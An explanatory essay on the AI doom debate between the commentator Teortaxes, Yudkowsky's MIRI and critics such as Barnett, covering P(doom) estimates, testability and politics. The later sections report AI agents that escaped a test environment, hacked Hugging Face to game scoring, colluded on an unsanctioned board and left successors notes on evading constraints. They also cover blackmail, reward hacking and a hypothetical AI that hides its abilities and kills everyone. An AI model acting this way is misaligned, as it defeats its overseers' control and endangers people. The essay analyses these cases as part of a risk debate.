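# Teortaxes and the case for AI doom: the dispute with Yudkowsky and the rationalists

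## Who Teortaxes is and what the dispute is about

Teortaxes (@teortaxesTex) is a pseudonymous commentator on artificial intelligence who posts on X, formerly Twitter. Teortaxes supports open weights, which means publishing a model's trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Teortaxes is also a self-described fan of DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that releases its models this way, and rejects the argument that AI doom is likely. AI doom means human extinction, or a permanent loss of human control over the future, caused by advanced AI.

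Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contributed most to the case for AI doom. The rationalists, the community that grew up around his writings and the forum LessWrong, have debated it for years. The effective altruists, who try to do the most good using evidence and reasoning, have debated it too. Their movement overlaps with the rationalists and funds much of the work on AI safety. Critics mainly object that nobody can test the argument and that it serves political ends.

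### The account

Teortaxes writes mostly short posts, which reach readers largely through other people's newsletters and essays. Interest in DeepSeek probably explains much of this reach. When the lab released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, many English-speaking readers wanted to learn about a company they had never followed, and Teortaxes was an obvious account to read. By that spring, AI news digests were listing it among the accounts they tracked. The essayist Gwern Branwen, who also writes under a pseudonym, links to it in a reading list on the lab, *‘DeepSeek’ directory*, along with interviews with DeepSeek's founder and articles on whether China is racing to build human-level AI. The link suggests that Teortaxes is respected as a DeepSeek watcher, but it doesn't show whether the account is right about extinction.

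### The case for AI doom

The case for AI doom has no official version. Yudkowsky opened *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) by admitting that he had tried and failed several times to write a well-organised list of reasons. He complained that people have different ideas of why humanity would survive, and that each wants their own objection dealt with first. The critics Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu found no single text that unites the AI safety community, so they answered Yudkowsky as its central figure in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), a reply to people who accuse their company, Mechanize, of helping to destroy the world.

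The fullest popular statement of the case for AI doom is the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published in September 2025. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a shorter account that MIRI staff posted on LessWrong a month earlier, makes much the same argument, though it was written independently of the book.

Both assume that AI will not stop at human level. Bensinger and colleagues point to the board game Go, where programs went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. They would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades off. Others expect it much sooner. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted in November 2026 that a "Superhuman AI Researcher", able to match the staff of an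 AI lab, would arrive in 2027, as Wennerberg (2026) reports in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* Forecasters treat such a system as a threshold because it could help build its own successor.

The argument starts with how engineers make these systems. They choose a network, a large amount of data and a measure of success, and an automatic procedure then adjusts billions of numbers until the score improves. Nobody writes the model's behaviour line by line, so Yudkowsky and Soares describe the result as grown rather than crafted. Engineers can't type a goal into the numbers, and they don't yet have a reliable way to tell from the numbers what goals a model has.

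Training rewards behaviour, and good behaviour can come from more than one goal. Suppose one model has the goals its developers intend, while another has a goal that merely coincided with their approval in every training example. Both earn the same score, so training does not favour the first. The book's main analogy is evolution, which selected human ancestors for leaving descendants and produced people who like sweet food and use contraception. The taste for sugar served reproduction well enough in the environment where it evolved, but no longer did so reliably once people could make whatever they liked. Alignment is the field's word for getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, and MIRI thinks present methods give no assurance of it for a system much more capable than the ones its developers tested.

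A system with the wrong goals might still be harmless if those goals were modest. The next step in the argument is supposed to rule this out. Almost any goal, from proving theorems to manufacturing some useless object, is easier to reach with more computers, money and energy, and harder to reach once the system has been switched off. So the system has a reason to gather resources and resist shutdown, even without malice or a survival instinct. The AI companies take this possibility seriously enough to plan for it. *The Problem* notes that one of the thresholds Anthropic associates with its fourth safety level is AI that can replicate, accumulate resources and avoid shutdown in the real world indefinitely.

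There is some evidence for this step. In a post marking the book's first anniversary, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares) and Sabien (2026) describe how swarms of AI agents at OpenAI spent the summer of 2026 coordinating to cheat on their tasks and acquire resources and internet access. No one had asked them to, and this is close to what one would expect from the argument. It is much weaker evidence about who would win a serious conflict.

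Yudkowsky is most confident on that point. In an early 2023 interview with two cryptocurrency podcasters (*Full Transcript: Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Bankless podcast*, on LessWrong), he defined a superintelligence as something that can beat any human, and human civilisation as a whole, at every cognitive task. He compared its advantage to that of the chess engine Stockfish, which does not always find the best possible move, but a person who overrules it will do worse. A superintelligence would have the same advantage over all of humanity on every subject, including building AI, so its lead would grow.

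Asked what this would look like, Yudkowsky described an AI that hides its abilities, orders proteins from a laboratory by email, and pays an unwitting person to mix them. It uses the result to build, in stages, microscopic machines that kill everyone at the same moment. He offered this as a plan for an AI only as clever as himself, and said that a cleverer one might think of something better. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project, an AI releases biological weapons that spread quietly through major cities, then uses drones to kill the survivors. The case for doom depends on the comparison with chess, where a beginner can be sure of losing to Stockfish without knowing how. It does not depend on either story, and the two differ in nearly every detail.

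In chess, both players start with the same pieces, but humans would begin a conflict with AI in control of the power stations, chip factories and armies. Anyone arguing from intelligence alone has to show that greater intelligence can overcome that advantage. Those who make the argument reply that human intelligence overcame a comparable disadvantage against every other animal. They also expect people to hand over much of the equipment voluntarily, because it is profitable to have AI run things.

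The last step is about learning from failure. Engineers usually make a technology safe by watching it fail and fixing it. Yudkowsky calls the problem with doing this for AI the "first critical try": developers can survive the failures of weak systems and learn from them, but the first failure of a system strong enough to defeat humanity leaves nobody to apply the lesson. The book compares this with a space probe, which engineers can test as much as they like on the ground but can't reach after launch. This step depends on how well the lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. Developers get many informative tries before the critical one if capability rises gradually and strong systems fail in much the same ways as slightly weaker ones, but they may get none if new abilities bring new kinds of failure.

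Bensinger and colleagues expect human extinction if anyone creates a superintelligence while the field's science and techniques remain close to what they are today. Someone could accept this conditional claim and still think extinction unlikely, because they expect governments to step in or the methods to improve first.

One of the more direct objections appears in a comment on a strategy statement that MIRI published in 2024. The commenter describes MIRI's picture as a single coherent agent with its own long-term values, which rapidly improves itself into something like a god and cares "almost literally 0%" about human welfare. The commenter doubts each part, arguing that advanced AI might arrive as many separate tools spread through the economy, as past technologies have, so that no single system could make secret plans for everyone. The commenter also thinks it would be odd for a system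 to end up with no concern for people after training on human data and careful inspection by human testers, but concedes that MIRI would object to the wording. MIRI's case requires only that the AI's concern for humans be too small or too strange to keep people alive when they are in the way, not that it be zero. The point about many separate tools is harder to answer, since the chess comparison assumes that humanity faces one opponent.

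### The call for a halt

MIRI believes that nothing less than a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development will prevent future misaligned systems from destroying humanity, so its stated objective is to convince the major powers to carry one out. In a 2023 essay for *Time*, Yudkowsky argued that an open letter calling for a six-month pause did not go far enough, and asked for an international ban on large training runs. The next year MIRI made this its purpose, and moved its priorities from technical alignment research to policy, communications and research on technical governance.

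It also makes what it calls a less dramatic request, for an "off-switch". Governments and labs would set up international controls over computing power now, along with quick procedures for using them, so that they could later choose to stop dangerous development. The halt is meant to be temporary. MIRI says in a footnote that never building smarter-than-human systems would be tragic, and that it wants humanity to build them once people know how to do so safely.

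### How likely its believers think it is

P(doom) is the probability a person assigns to AI doom. The term began as shorthand among rationalists and AI researchers and, according to the Wikipedia article *P(doom)*, became prominent in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. People use it for different outcomes. Some mean only extinction, while a 2023 survey of AI researchers asked about extinction or "similarly severe and permanent disempowerment" within a hundred years. By one informal convention, anyone whose P(doom) is above 10% is a "doomer", though some of them dislike the label.

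Estimates of the risk vary widely. The commenter under MIRI's statement thought several MIRI staff put the chance of doom this century above 80% without a global pause, and gave a personal figure below 20%. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10%. His figure became public during an uproar that began with the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon. In a post quoted by Wennerberg, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris suggested a chance of about 20% that within a year AI misalignment would stop his readers from living normally, through death, enslavement or collateral damage such as a major war. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) put the odds then circulating among leading researchers at "10%, 20%, sometimes far higher".

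Effective altruists also give much lower numbers. *My AI vibes are shifting*, a post on the movement's forum, reports a drop from about 5% to about 1%, based on feel. Robins (2025) tried to calculate the probability in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, and the sequel, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, explains the method. It assigns a probability to each of eleven reasons for thinking that humanity will be fine, such as that solving alignment is tractable or that a misaligned superintelligence would spare people, and works out the chance of doom from these. The result was around 37.5%. If doom happens only when all eleven reasons fail, and the reasons are independent and equally probable, each needs a probability of only about 8.5% to produce that result (0.915¹¹ ≈ 0.376), so a person can find every reason implausible and still be far from certain of doom.

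Robins thought 37.5% far too high, and cut it to account for biases and other factors that the model left out. The sequel gives the result as 3.38%, which does not match the 2.76% in the first title. The corrections together reduced the odds of doom from 3:5 to about 1:29, a factor of about seventeen, and affected the final number more than any one of the eleven claims. A year later Robins's estimate was 17.42%, partly because the probabilities of some of those claims had changed. Two decimal places overstate the precision of a figure that can move this far in a year, but showing the calculation lets a reader see where two people disagree.

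Showing that Yudkowsky is overconfident gives MIRI's staff a reason to come down from 80%, but Hubinger's estimate of at least 10% doesn't require that confidence. Even a 10% chance of everyone dying is an emergency on any ordinary view of risk. MIRI explains part of the gap between these estimates by saying that many people at more diplomatic organisations privately agree with it but soften the message in public, which is hard for outsiders to check.

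The number does affect what people want done. The commenter at under 20% expects AI to be very good for people now alive, and calls the demand to shut down the field premature. The writer at 1% still considers AI a very serious issue, but would prefer to spend the next two years understanding it, not necessarily pushing for a slowdown. An attack on Yudkowsky's confidence may therefore be relevant after all to the case for a shutdown, the most drastic remedy.

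### What the two sides share

Teortaxes opposes the case for AI doom but doesn't think the whole subject is hype, as some other opponents do. The technology critic Paris Marx, for example, has called apocalypse scenarios a "science fictional storyline" that makes the AI companies' products seem more impressive and draws attention from more ordinary harms, as Wennerberg reports. In February 2026 the Teortaxes account wrote that many humans may become unemployable, which makes sense only if machines are going to do a large share of human work better or more cheaply than people can. MIRI would probably agree, and it isn't hostile to the technology as such, since it hopes to see smarter-than-human systems one day.

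An opponent who accepts that AI will be this powerful cannot dismiss the case at the outset the way Marx does. They have to dispute MIRI's beliefs about the goals such systems will have or about people's ability to contain them. Teortaxes rejects the claim that AI will *probably* kill everyone, but that is compatible with seeing a substantial risk, since a person who put the risk at 15% would reject it too. Mass unemployability is also a danger in its own right, and systems that did exactly what their owners wanted could cause it.

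## Can the case for AI doom be tested?

Some critics who expect AI to become very powerful say the case for doom isn't science, because nothing that happens before the disaster could count against it. Others say that language models were a test of it and that it failed. Critics often make both complaints, but the two conflict, because a theory that has failed a test must be testable.

Teortaxes is hard to place in this part of the dispute. Marginal Revolution's *Roko on AI risk* (March 2025) reprinted a list of claims about AI risk that Roko, an early adherent of the LessWrong movement, now considers wrong. The post ends by mentioning a comment by Teortaxes but doesn't quote it, so readers of the reprint can't tell which items Teortaxes accepted. The newsletters and forums that usually quote Teortaxes don't seem to have reported any direct argument with Yudkowsky about whether the doom case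 is true. Nor do they seem to have reported any post in which Teortaxes calls the case unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation would count against it. Other critics have made that charge in detail, but Teortaxes may not share all their arguments.

### The charge

Matthew Barnett, the commenter who answered MIRI's 2024 strategy statement with a P(doom) below 20%, found MIRI's arguments hard to pin down because they relied on analogies and metaphors. He complained that its researchers rarely predict anything new about the years before doom. He thought a model of the world that supports such sweeping and confident claims should also produce some predictions that other people could check. He knew of no major prediction about AI that MIRI had made and seen confirmed in twenty years.

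In November 2025 Barnett and two colleagues expanded this into the fullest published version of the charge, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They run an AI company and published the essay on its website, so they have an obvious interest in the answer, but anyone can check much of what they say against Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In the book's chapter on why AI would have the wrong goals, they found a fictional dialogue of roughly 800 words, more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company, and effectively no empirical research. They ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about the weaker systems that come before superintelligence, and say it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof.

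Their essay makes three complaints that need separate answers: that no observation could count against the theory, that it predicts nothing distinctive before the disaster, and that its defenders changed the argument after their predictions failed.

### Could any observation count against it?

Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations its training never covered, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues think this should count against the doom case. Yudkowsky and Soares say a chatbot's friendliness is very weak evidence about its goals, because the company trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. Someone could share food for many reasons, including to poison everybody, but they argue that nobody should believe in such a plan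 without specific evidence.

The comparison leaves out the chatbot's training. People trust the coworker partly because they know a lot about other human beings, and partly because nobody has spent months rewarding the coworker for seeming generous. A chatbot is more like a job candidate who has rehearsed every answer with a coach. The employer still learns something from the interview, since coaching doesn't work on everyone, but less than if the candidate hadn't been coached.

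An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose someone starts at 90% for doom. They think today's models would behave well with probability 0.5 if doom is coming and 0.9 if it isn't. The models do behave well. The two possibilities now have weights of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the new estimate is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.09), or about 83%. If they think instead that good behaviour has the same probability either way, say 0.9, the estimate stays at 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.09) = 90%.

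Someone can stay at 90% without breaking any rule of reasoning if they think good behaviour is equally likely with or without doom. But then bad behaviour is also equally likely either way, so they can't use a chatbot's misconduct as support. In the version where good behaviour lowered the estimate to 83%, bad behaviour would have raised it to about 98%. According to Barnett and colleagues, the online appendix to Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists six cases of misconduct, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4 and Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", as just what a theory of alien drives predicts. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore ought to lower their estimate at least a little when models behave well.

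TurnTrout, a LessWrong user who is also critical of MIRI, used similar reasoning to argue against calling its theory "unfalsifiable". MIRI seems to have grown more confident over the years, so it must have seen evidence that was more likely if its theory was true. Different evidence could therefore have made it less confident. Critics who cite ChatGPT's good manners against the doom case likewise assume that the case predicted worse manners.

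The estimate also depends on the number of independent observations. Five, each as strong as the good behaviour in the example, would lower it from 90% to about 32%. Barnett and colleagues write as if ordinary use adds evidence every day, while Yudkowsky and Soares treat friendliness as a single fact with a single cause. Yudkowsky and Soares are probably closer to the truth when the evidence is a million conversations with the same model, since these mostly reflect the same training. A new model with new capabilities is more likely to count as an independent observation, and companies have released many such models.

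If someone built a superintelligence by present methods and people survived, that would refute the doom case, but nobody would want to rely on that test. Rationalists answering the charge pointed out that a claim can be hard to check and still be true, and that people should be suspicious of high confidence in such a claim. That seems fair, and it makes Yudkowsky's near-certainty harder to defend than an estimate of 10%.

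A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues objected to the demand for experiments itself. If people can work out how a model might deceive its trainers, and current models just aren't capable enough to do it, the commenter argued, the lack of examples isn't reassuring. The commenter added that when researchers produce examples, people dismiss them as artificial. This is a good reason to worry about deception, but showing that a future system could deceive its trainers doesn't show that it probably will, and Barnett disputes the probability.

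### What does it predict before the disaster?

One rationalist reply to Barnett uses the analogy of a dog in a burning room. Watching the fire can test the claim that it will kill the dog against the view that it will go out, but not against the view that it will grow and the dog will survive. Similarly, people who expected doom also expected human-level AI within their lifetimes, and expected it to act as an agent with its own goals, when many people expected neither. If they were right about this, it counts for less against Teortaxes and Barnett, because both take powerful AI seriously.

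The same reply claims that falsifiability is symmetric, meaning that if two theories have made the same predictions so far, each is as untested as the other. Another LessWrong user disagreed. If one theory implies that the sky is green, another that it isn't, and a third that it could be either, the third can't be proved wrong, whatever the other two predict. The doom case comes close to the third theory when its defenders say only that a model may behave well or badly until it is strong enough to win. Barnett's view is easier to prove wrong, since it implies that developers will be able to keep models well behaved as the models get stronger.

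Yudkowsky answers the demand for earlier predictions by saying that endpoints can be easier to predict than the steps on the way. Barnett called this a cop-out, but there are real cases of it. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, yet the chance that it lasts an hour is about one in a billion billion. Leonardo da Vinci guessed that people would fly, because birds do, centuries before anyone had a working design.

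Physicists can be sure about the atom because they have measured huge numbers of others like it, but nobody has a record of past superintelligences. A theory that correctly predicts an endpoint usually also predicts some of what happens before it. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will be next week, and climate forecasts for 2100 come with forecasts for 2040. Barnett accepted that chemists can sometimes predict the final products of a reaction better than its unstable stages, but asked why AI should have an equally predictable endpoint, and why everyone would die in it.

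He found similar problems with the Stockfish comparison. It treats AI as a single opponent and assumes that only one side can win and that the AI wants to win. It also doesn't define "winning". An AI might end up with more resources than people have without killing them.

The doom case has few predictions to support it, so it depends heavily on the analogy with evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced people who use contraception. Barnett and colleagues think this is the wrong comparison. Evolution acts only on the genome, which contains far less information than a brain and nothing of what a person learns in life. Gradient descent directly adjusts every one of a model's numbers during training. That makes it more like learning, which can be quite predictable. For example, a child raised where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very likely grow up to condemn it.

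This weakens the analogy with evolution a good deal. But the child starts with a human brain, and the dispute is over whether an AI will absorb human values in the same way. It is also easier to predict what people will say about moneylending than what they will do once they are rich and nobody is watching.

### Did its defenders change the argument?

Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models or how easy it would be to make them behave in a friendly way, and have since insisted that their theory was always compatible with both. Roko gives a more specific list in Marginal Revolution. He recalls the claim that AIs would be alien because the range of possible minds is vast, and answers that companies built the first successful ones out of human language. He also recalls the claim that an AI would understand human values only once it was too strong to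 correct, and answers that language models learned them early. Another claim on his list is that a single program in somebody's basement could improve itself overnight and kill everyone by morning.

The basement story looks like the clearest failure, because today's leading systems came from companies with enormous budgets and data centres. Another critic, commenting on MIRI's 2024 statement, remembered Yudkowsky mocking the neural-network approach those companies use and playing down the importance of computing power.

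The result is more mixed for human values. A model that describes human values accurately may not act on them, just as a fraudster can understand honesty, and MIRI's present argument is about what an AI would want. But some of its older illustrations were about machines that grant a wish literally and disastrously, like the enchanted broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice". Language models, by contrast, usually understand what people mean by an everyday request.

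People should drop a premise that turns out to be false. It would be suspicious only if they dropped several and stayed as confident as before, because each presumably gave the conclusion some support. One defender of MIRI answered that ChatGPT counts against a prediction about superintelligence only if superintelligence will resemble ChatGPT. A critic replied that superintelligence will at least begin as an expensive neural network that understands human concepts. The critic's argument is stronger. The central claim of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is about AI trained by methods like the current ones, so they can't easily say that today's models are too different to count.

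OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 also casts some doubt on two of Roko's corrections. He wrote that neural networks can't resist changes to their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, because developers can always retrain a model that misbehaves. He also expected training to eliminate perverse generalisations of what the developers wanted.

### The evidence of 2026

In July OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of an unreleased model with its guardrails turned off. Willison (2026) writes in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that the model broke out of its isolated test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat by stealing the answers. In August an independent investigation by the evaluation group METR partly revised this account. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had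 communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scoring them rather than stealing the answers.

Defenders of the doom case can treat this as close to a confirmed prediction. Yudkowsky and colleagues trace the first breakouts within OpenAI to May, two months before agents began hacking other companies. Scott Alexander, a blogger close to the rationalists, argued in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* that anyone who had read about AI risk should have expected something like it. He found it hard to understand people who changed their minds because of the incident.

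They may have had good reason to. With the invented numbers from earlier, bad behaviour raises a believer's estimate from 90% to 98%, but a sceptic's from 10% to about 36%. The sceptic can avoid most of that rise only by having expected such behaviour anyway, as Barnett and colleagues arguably did. Eight months before the break-in, they listed reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers didn't intend, among the most plausible risks from AI. They could describe what happened in July as the same fault on a much larger scale, with no plan to kill anyone.

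The design of the test supports that description. David Spies, whom Astral Codex Ten quotes, looked into the benchmark, ExploitGym. It gave the AI a known weakness and asked it to use that weakness to attack a system. The systems also had other weaknesses, which the designers did not remove. They had a language model judge afterwards whether the AI had used the intended one, so the AI sometimes had to guess. Alexander concluded that hacking the answer key was the only way to get a good score, and worried that companies may be training models on tasks with similar flaws. Flawed training tasks would be a mundane cause, but they would not be reassuring, because MIRI's argument does not depend on the AI being malicious.

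The break-in does little to settle whether AI drives are alien. Yudkowsky and colleagues describe agents that debated, pressured one another and chose leaders, which sounds rather human. Barnett and colleagues had already said the same of the six cases in the book's appendix, noting that Hitler was a real person. But another commenter on the effective altruists' forum thought the question was a distraction, because one superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous enough.

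Buck Shlegeris warned others who share his worry about misalignment not to claim too much. He suspected that OpenAI had given some of the models no alignment training, in which case their behaviour can't show that such training fails. Astral Codex Ten quotes the warning with approval but calls the suspicion a guess. OpenAI had said only that the model lacked the filters that normally stop it from pursuing dangerous hacking.

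Alexander also criticised the economist Tyler Cowen, who he thought was taking comfort from how little harm the break-in did. He wrote that a patient diagnosed with cancer shouldn't decide that it is mild because the first symptom is a mild cough. That reasoning works for cancer because doctors know how the disease usually develops. Nobody has that knowledge about AI, so the small amount of damage is weak evidence for either side.

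The break-in is more informative about whether developers will get to learn from their failures. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that slow progress wouldn't help much. They compare building AI to trying to enslave dragons, which would roast their captors once they grew up, however long that took. Barnett and colleagues reply that nobody knows how dragons grow up. They expect AI to go through a long middle stage in which, like Microsoft, it couldn't easily be shut off but couldn't take over the world either. During that stage people would notice problems and fix them, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

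The July agents fit this description fairly well. They got past OpenAI's controls and stayed loose for almost a week, according to Reuters reporting cited by Astral Codex Ten. OpenAI then deactivated the research prototype and, according to its chief executive, Sam Altman, paused training, so the company did get another try. But Reuters also reported that one agent left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to get free of OpenAI's internal constraints, which means that agents as well as developers may learn from a failed escape.

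In October METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. Critics of the doom case can argue that the low risk leaves time to improve safety methods. Yudkowsky's side can reply that a model that is safe because it is weak gives no assurance about a stronger one. METR was also not confident that its review would have detected a higher risk. If it would not have, a reassuring result was likely whether or not the risk was high, and should change people's estimates very little.

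The two sides expect different things from here. If Barnett is right, companies should be able to fix what went wrong in July, and stronger models should escape less often. More escapes after serious repairs would count against him, while fewer would count against Yudkowsky only if the models had not learned to hide what they were doing. Beth Barnes of METR, whom Astral Codex Ten also quotes, praised OpenAI's policy of not training its models against a detector that reads their reasoning, since such training might teach a model to conceal its bad intentions while keeping them. If companies abandon that policy, a model's good behavior will be even weaker evidence against Yudkowsky than it is now.

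## Does the case for AI doom serve political ends?

In early 2026 Anthropic and the US military were arguing over whether the company could forbid some military uses of its models. In a post on 27 February, as the government moved to blacklist Anthropic, Teortaxes recalled thinking in 2023 that "unaligned utilitarians" could steer state policy, and said the state would now crush them.

Utilitarians want to maximise total wellbeing, and many effective altruists hold the same view or a similar one. Teortaxes therefore seems to have meant Anthropic's leaders and the movement they came from. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, and his sister and co-founder Daniela once lived in a group house with Holden Karnofsky, who helped create effective altruism and married Daniela in 2017. Yudkowsky is a less likely target, since he wants governments to stop Anthropic and every other AI developer.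 "Unaligned" usually describes AI systems with the wrong goals. By applying it to people, Teortaxes suggested that they resembled the AI they feared, a capable agent pursuing goals that nobody else had chosen.

### What is the accusation?

Critics who say that the case for AI doom serves political ends may mean that its supporters don't believe it, that they believe it but also want power for their own group, or that safety policies would leave a few companies or one government in control of AI, whatever anyone intended. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. For example, a leaked email might show that a supporter lied, but it wouldn't show what effect a law would have.

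Teortaxes's February post comes closest to accusing sincere people of wanting power. Anyone with a moral aim, including a utilitarian, has a reason to want influence over the state. But this is weak evidence of anything sinister, because anti-smoking campaigners and supporters of open weights want such influence too.

*Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, makes a more specific complaint about utilitarians. It argues that a large share of the people developing AI are utilitarians or lean that way, that they imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs, and that they might risk human extinction to create it. If so, they worry too little about extinction, which is hard to square with the idea that they exaggerate the risk for political gain.

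Newsletters that quote Teortaxes don't seem to have reported any post accusing believers in AI doom of faking their fears. Some rationalists accuse effective altruists of hiding their worries. Bensinger of MIRI complained that effective altruists think too strategically about how to spin things, when they should just report their impressions. He also blamed them for supplying early money and talent to two of the leading AI companies. Another critic on LessWrong pointed out that Dustin Moskovitz, who funds much of the movement's work, has money invested in Anthropic. That conflict of interest gives people a reason to go easy on an AI company rather than to fake fears about AI.

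### Did the state crush them?

Teortaxes was right that a government can overpower an AI lab, since it has an army and police. *Alignment to Evil* makes the same point about DeepSeek, which would obviously lose any major disagreement with the Chinese government, and mentions Anthropic's quarrel with the US military as a Western parallel. Zvi Mowshowitz, a rationalist who writes a newsletter about AI, noted in *AI #179 Part 2* (2026) that the Trump administration also used export controls to shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 model for a time. But by then the White House was also sending its draft rules for testing frontier models to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so it was still dealing with Anthropic after trying to blacklist it.

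The forecast was less accurate about the wider safety movement. By the time of that issue of Mowshowitz's newsletter, members of both parties in Congress were sponsoring bills on frontier AI. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require AI companies to publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents. Another bipartisan pair, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, had introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to be able to shut a model down in a crisis. Mowshowitz supported the second bill and was undecided on the first, which in that version would have permanently overridden state laws. Introducing a bill is much easier than passing one, but these legislators were proposing the kind of rules that safety advocates ask for, which is hard to reconcile with the forecast that the state would crush those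 advocates.

This doesn't mean that utilitarians are running the country. Lieu presented his bill as a response to incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, and many people who distrust AI have never worried about extinction. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Crémieux, who complained that protesters against data centres talk about water and farmland but hardly ever mention AI killing everyone.

Each side also has a motive to describe the other as the powerful one. According to Mowshowitz, the lobbying group Leading the Future gets most of its money from OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its leaders told Politico Magazine that they were David and that Goliath was the "doomers", their name for a loose collection of nonprofits, political committees and media outlets. A few months earlier, Teortaxes had predicted that the state would crush much the same people.

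### The exchanges about DeepSeek

Mowshowitz is the rationalist whose replies to Teortaxes are easiest to find. Most are about DeepSeek, and none of the posts they answer accuses Mowshowitz of bad faith.

In *On DeepSeek's r1* (January 2025), he quoted Teortaxes several times on what DeepSeek would do next. Teortaxes expected the lab to train models in pairs, one setting problems and the other solving them, and predicted the end of the usual method, in which people rate a model's answers. Zack Davis asked what would happen to safety once humans were out of the loop, adding that one needn't be an "ideological doomer" to worry. Teortaxes suggested rewarding both models for being "very nice" and said it would then be "mostly smooth sailing", but conceded that this might be harder than it sounded.

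Mowshowitz laughed at the concession and agreed with it. He thought two nice models would not be enough, and that even if alignment proved fairly easy, somebody would still have to work on it. But he considered the paired training worth trying. This is a disagreement about engineering. Teortaxes thought developers could probably get good behaviour by rewarding it, and Yudkowsky distrusts that step.

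They clashed again a few days later over whether DeepSeek was telling the truth. The lab had put the computing cost of training its V3 model at about $5.5 million. Alexandr Wang claimed on television that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, advanced Nvidia chips that US export controls were meant to keep out of China. In a post, Teortaxes called this a conspiracy theory and predicted that technically literate people would recognise those who spread it as frauds. The post ended with "Whale Will Never Lie To Us", a reference to DeepSeek's whale logo. In *DeepSeek Panic at the App Store* (January 2025), Mowshowitz called this an "uncharacteristically naive take". He wrote that AI companies do lie, and that people who make false claims about AI rarely suffer for it.

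The line about the whale was probably at least half a joke, and Mowshowitz accepted the claim it was meant to defend. He believed that DeepSeek had done the final training run for about $5.5 million, though he thought the whole project had cost far more. He also rejected a claim by the entrepreneur Neal Khosla that DeepSeek was a Chinese government operation to make American AI unprofitable. He agreed with Teortaxes that the Chinese Communist Party did not see what DeepSeek had achieved.

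They differed about whether to be pleased. Mowshowitz believed that DeepSeek sincerely intended to build human-level AI and give it to everyone, and that it had no plan for making this end well. He expected the party to object once it understood, because it wants to stay in control. In *DeepSeek Lemon, It's Wednesday* (January 2025), he wrote that nobody at DeepSeek was his enemy, but that the lab was "liable to get us all killed" if it kept going. DeepSeek's sincerity did not reassure him. By the same standard, people who fear AI doom may be sincere, but that shouldn't reassure anyone about the effects of their policies.

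Mowshowitz wanted the United States to cooperate with China on safety, and feared that Americans would respond to DeepSeek with a reckless race. But he also supported export controls on chips, which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had called the main limit on what the lab could do. Someone who admires DeepSeek could reasonably see this as hostile to Chinese labs in practice. Mowshowitz's defence is that he wants all frontier development to be safer, and that selling chips to a lab with no safety plan doesn't help.

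Dario Amodei is more open to the charge of serving one state. In an essay that same week, he called for stronger export controls so that the United States and its allies could take a commanding and long-lasting lead. The podcaster Nathan Labenz counted 24 uses of "control" in the essay, all about exports, and found no mention of "safety" or "alignment". Mowshowitz called it jingoism and said he was deeply disappointed, since safety was the reason Anthropic existed. Mowshowitz is one of the best-known people worried about AI, and his criticism suggests that Amodei's focus on an American victory is not typical of them.

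### Why released weights worry them

The main rationalist objection to open weights is that anyone who downloads them can retrain the model until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Mowshowitz wrote in *On DeepSeek's r1* that this retraining is trivial, that no known alignment technique survives it, and that nobody can take the weights back once others have copies. He was addressing supporters of open weights in general, in a separate part of the post from his replies to Teortaxes.

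DeepSeek added to the problem by turning V3, an ordinary chat model, into R1, which reasons at length before it answers. The lab hadn't published the cost of this step, so Mowshowitz asked Claude and got a guess of two to three million dollars' worth of computing. Many groups could afford that, so a company that releases an ordinary model has more or less released the reasoning version as well, even if it never builds one.

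Mowshowitz expected some people to use a powerful open model for terrorism or hacking, and others to tell it to improve itself or take over the world, perhaps for fun. He didn't think R1 was capable enough for the worst of this, and told his readers not to panic. By 2026 he admitted that the dangerous level of capability was higher than he had expected. But he thought open models would probably match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos within a year.

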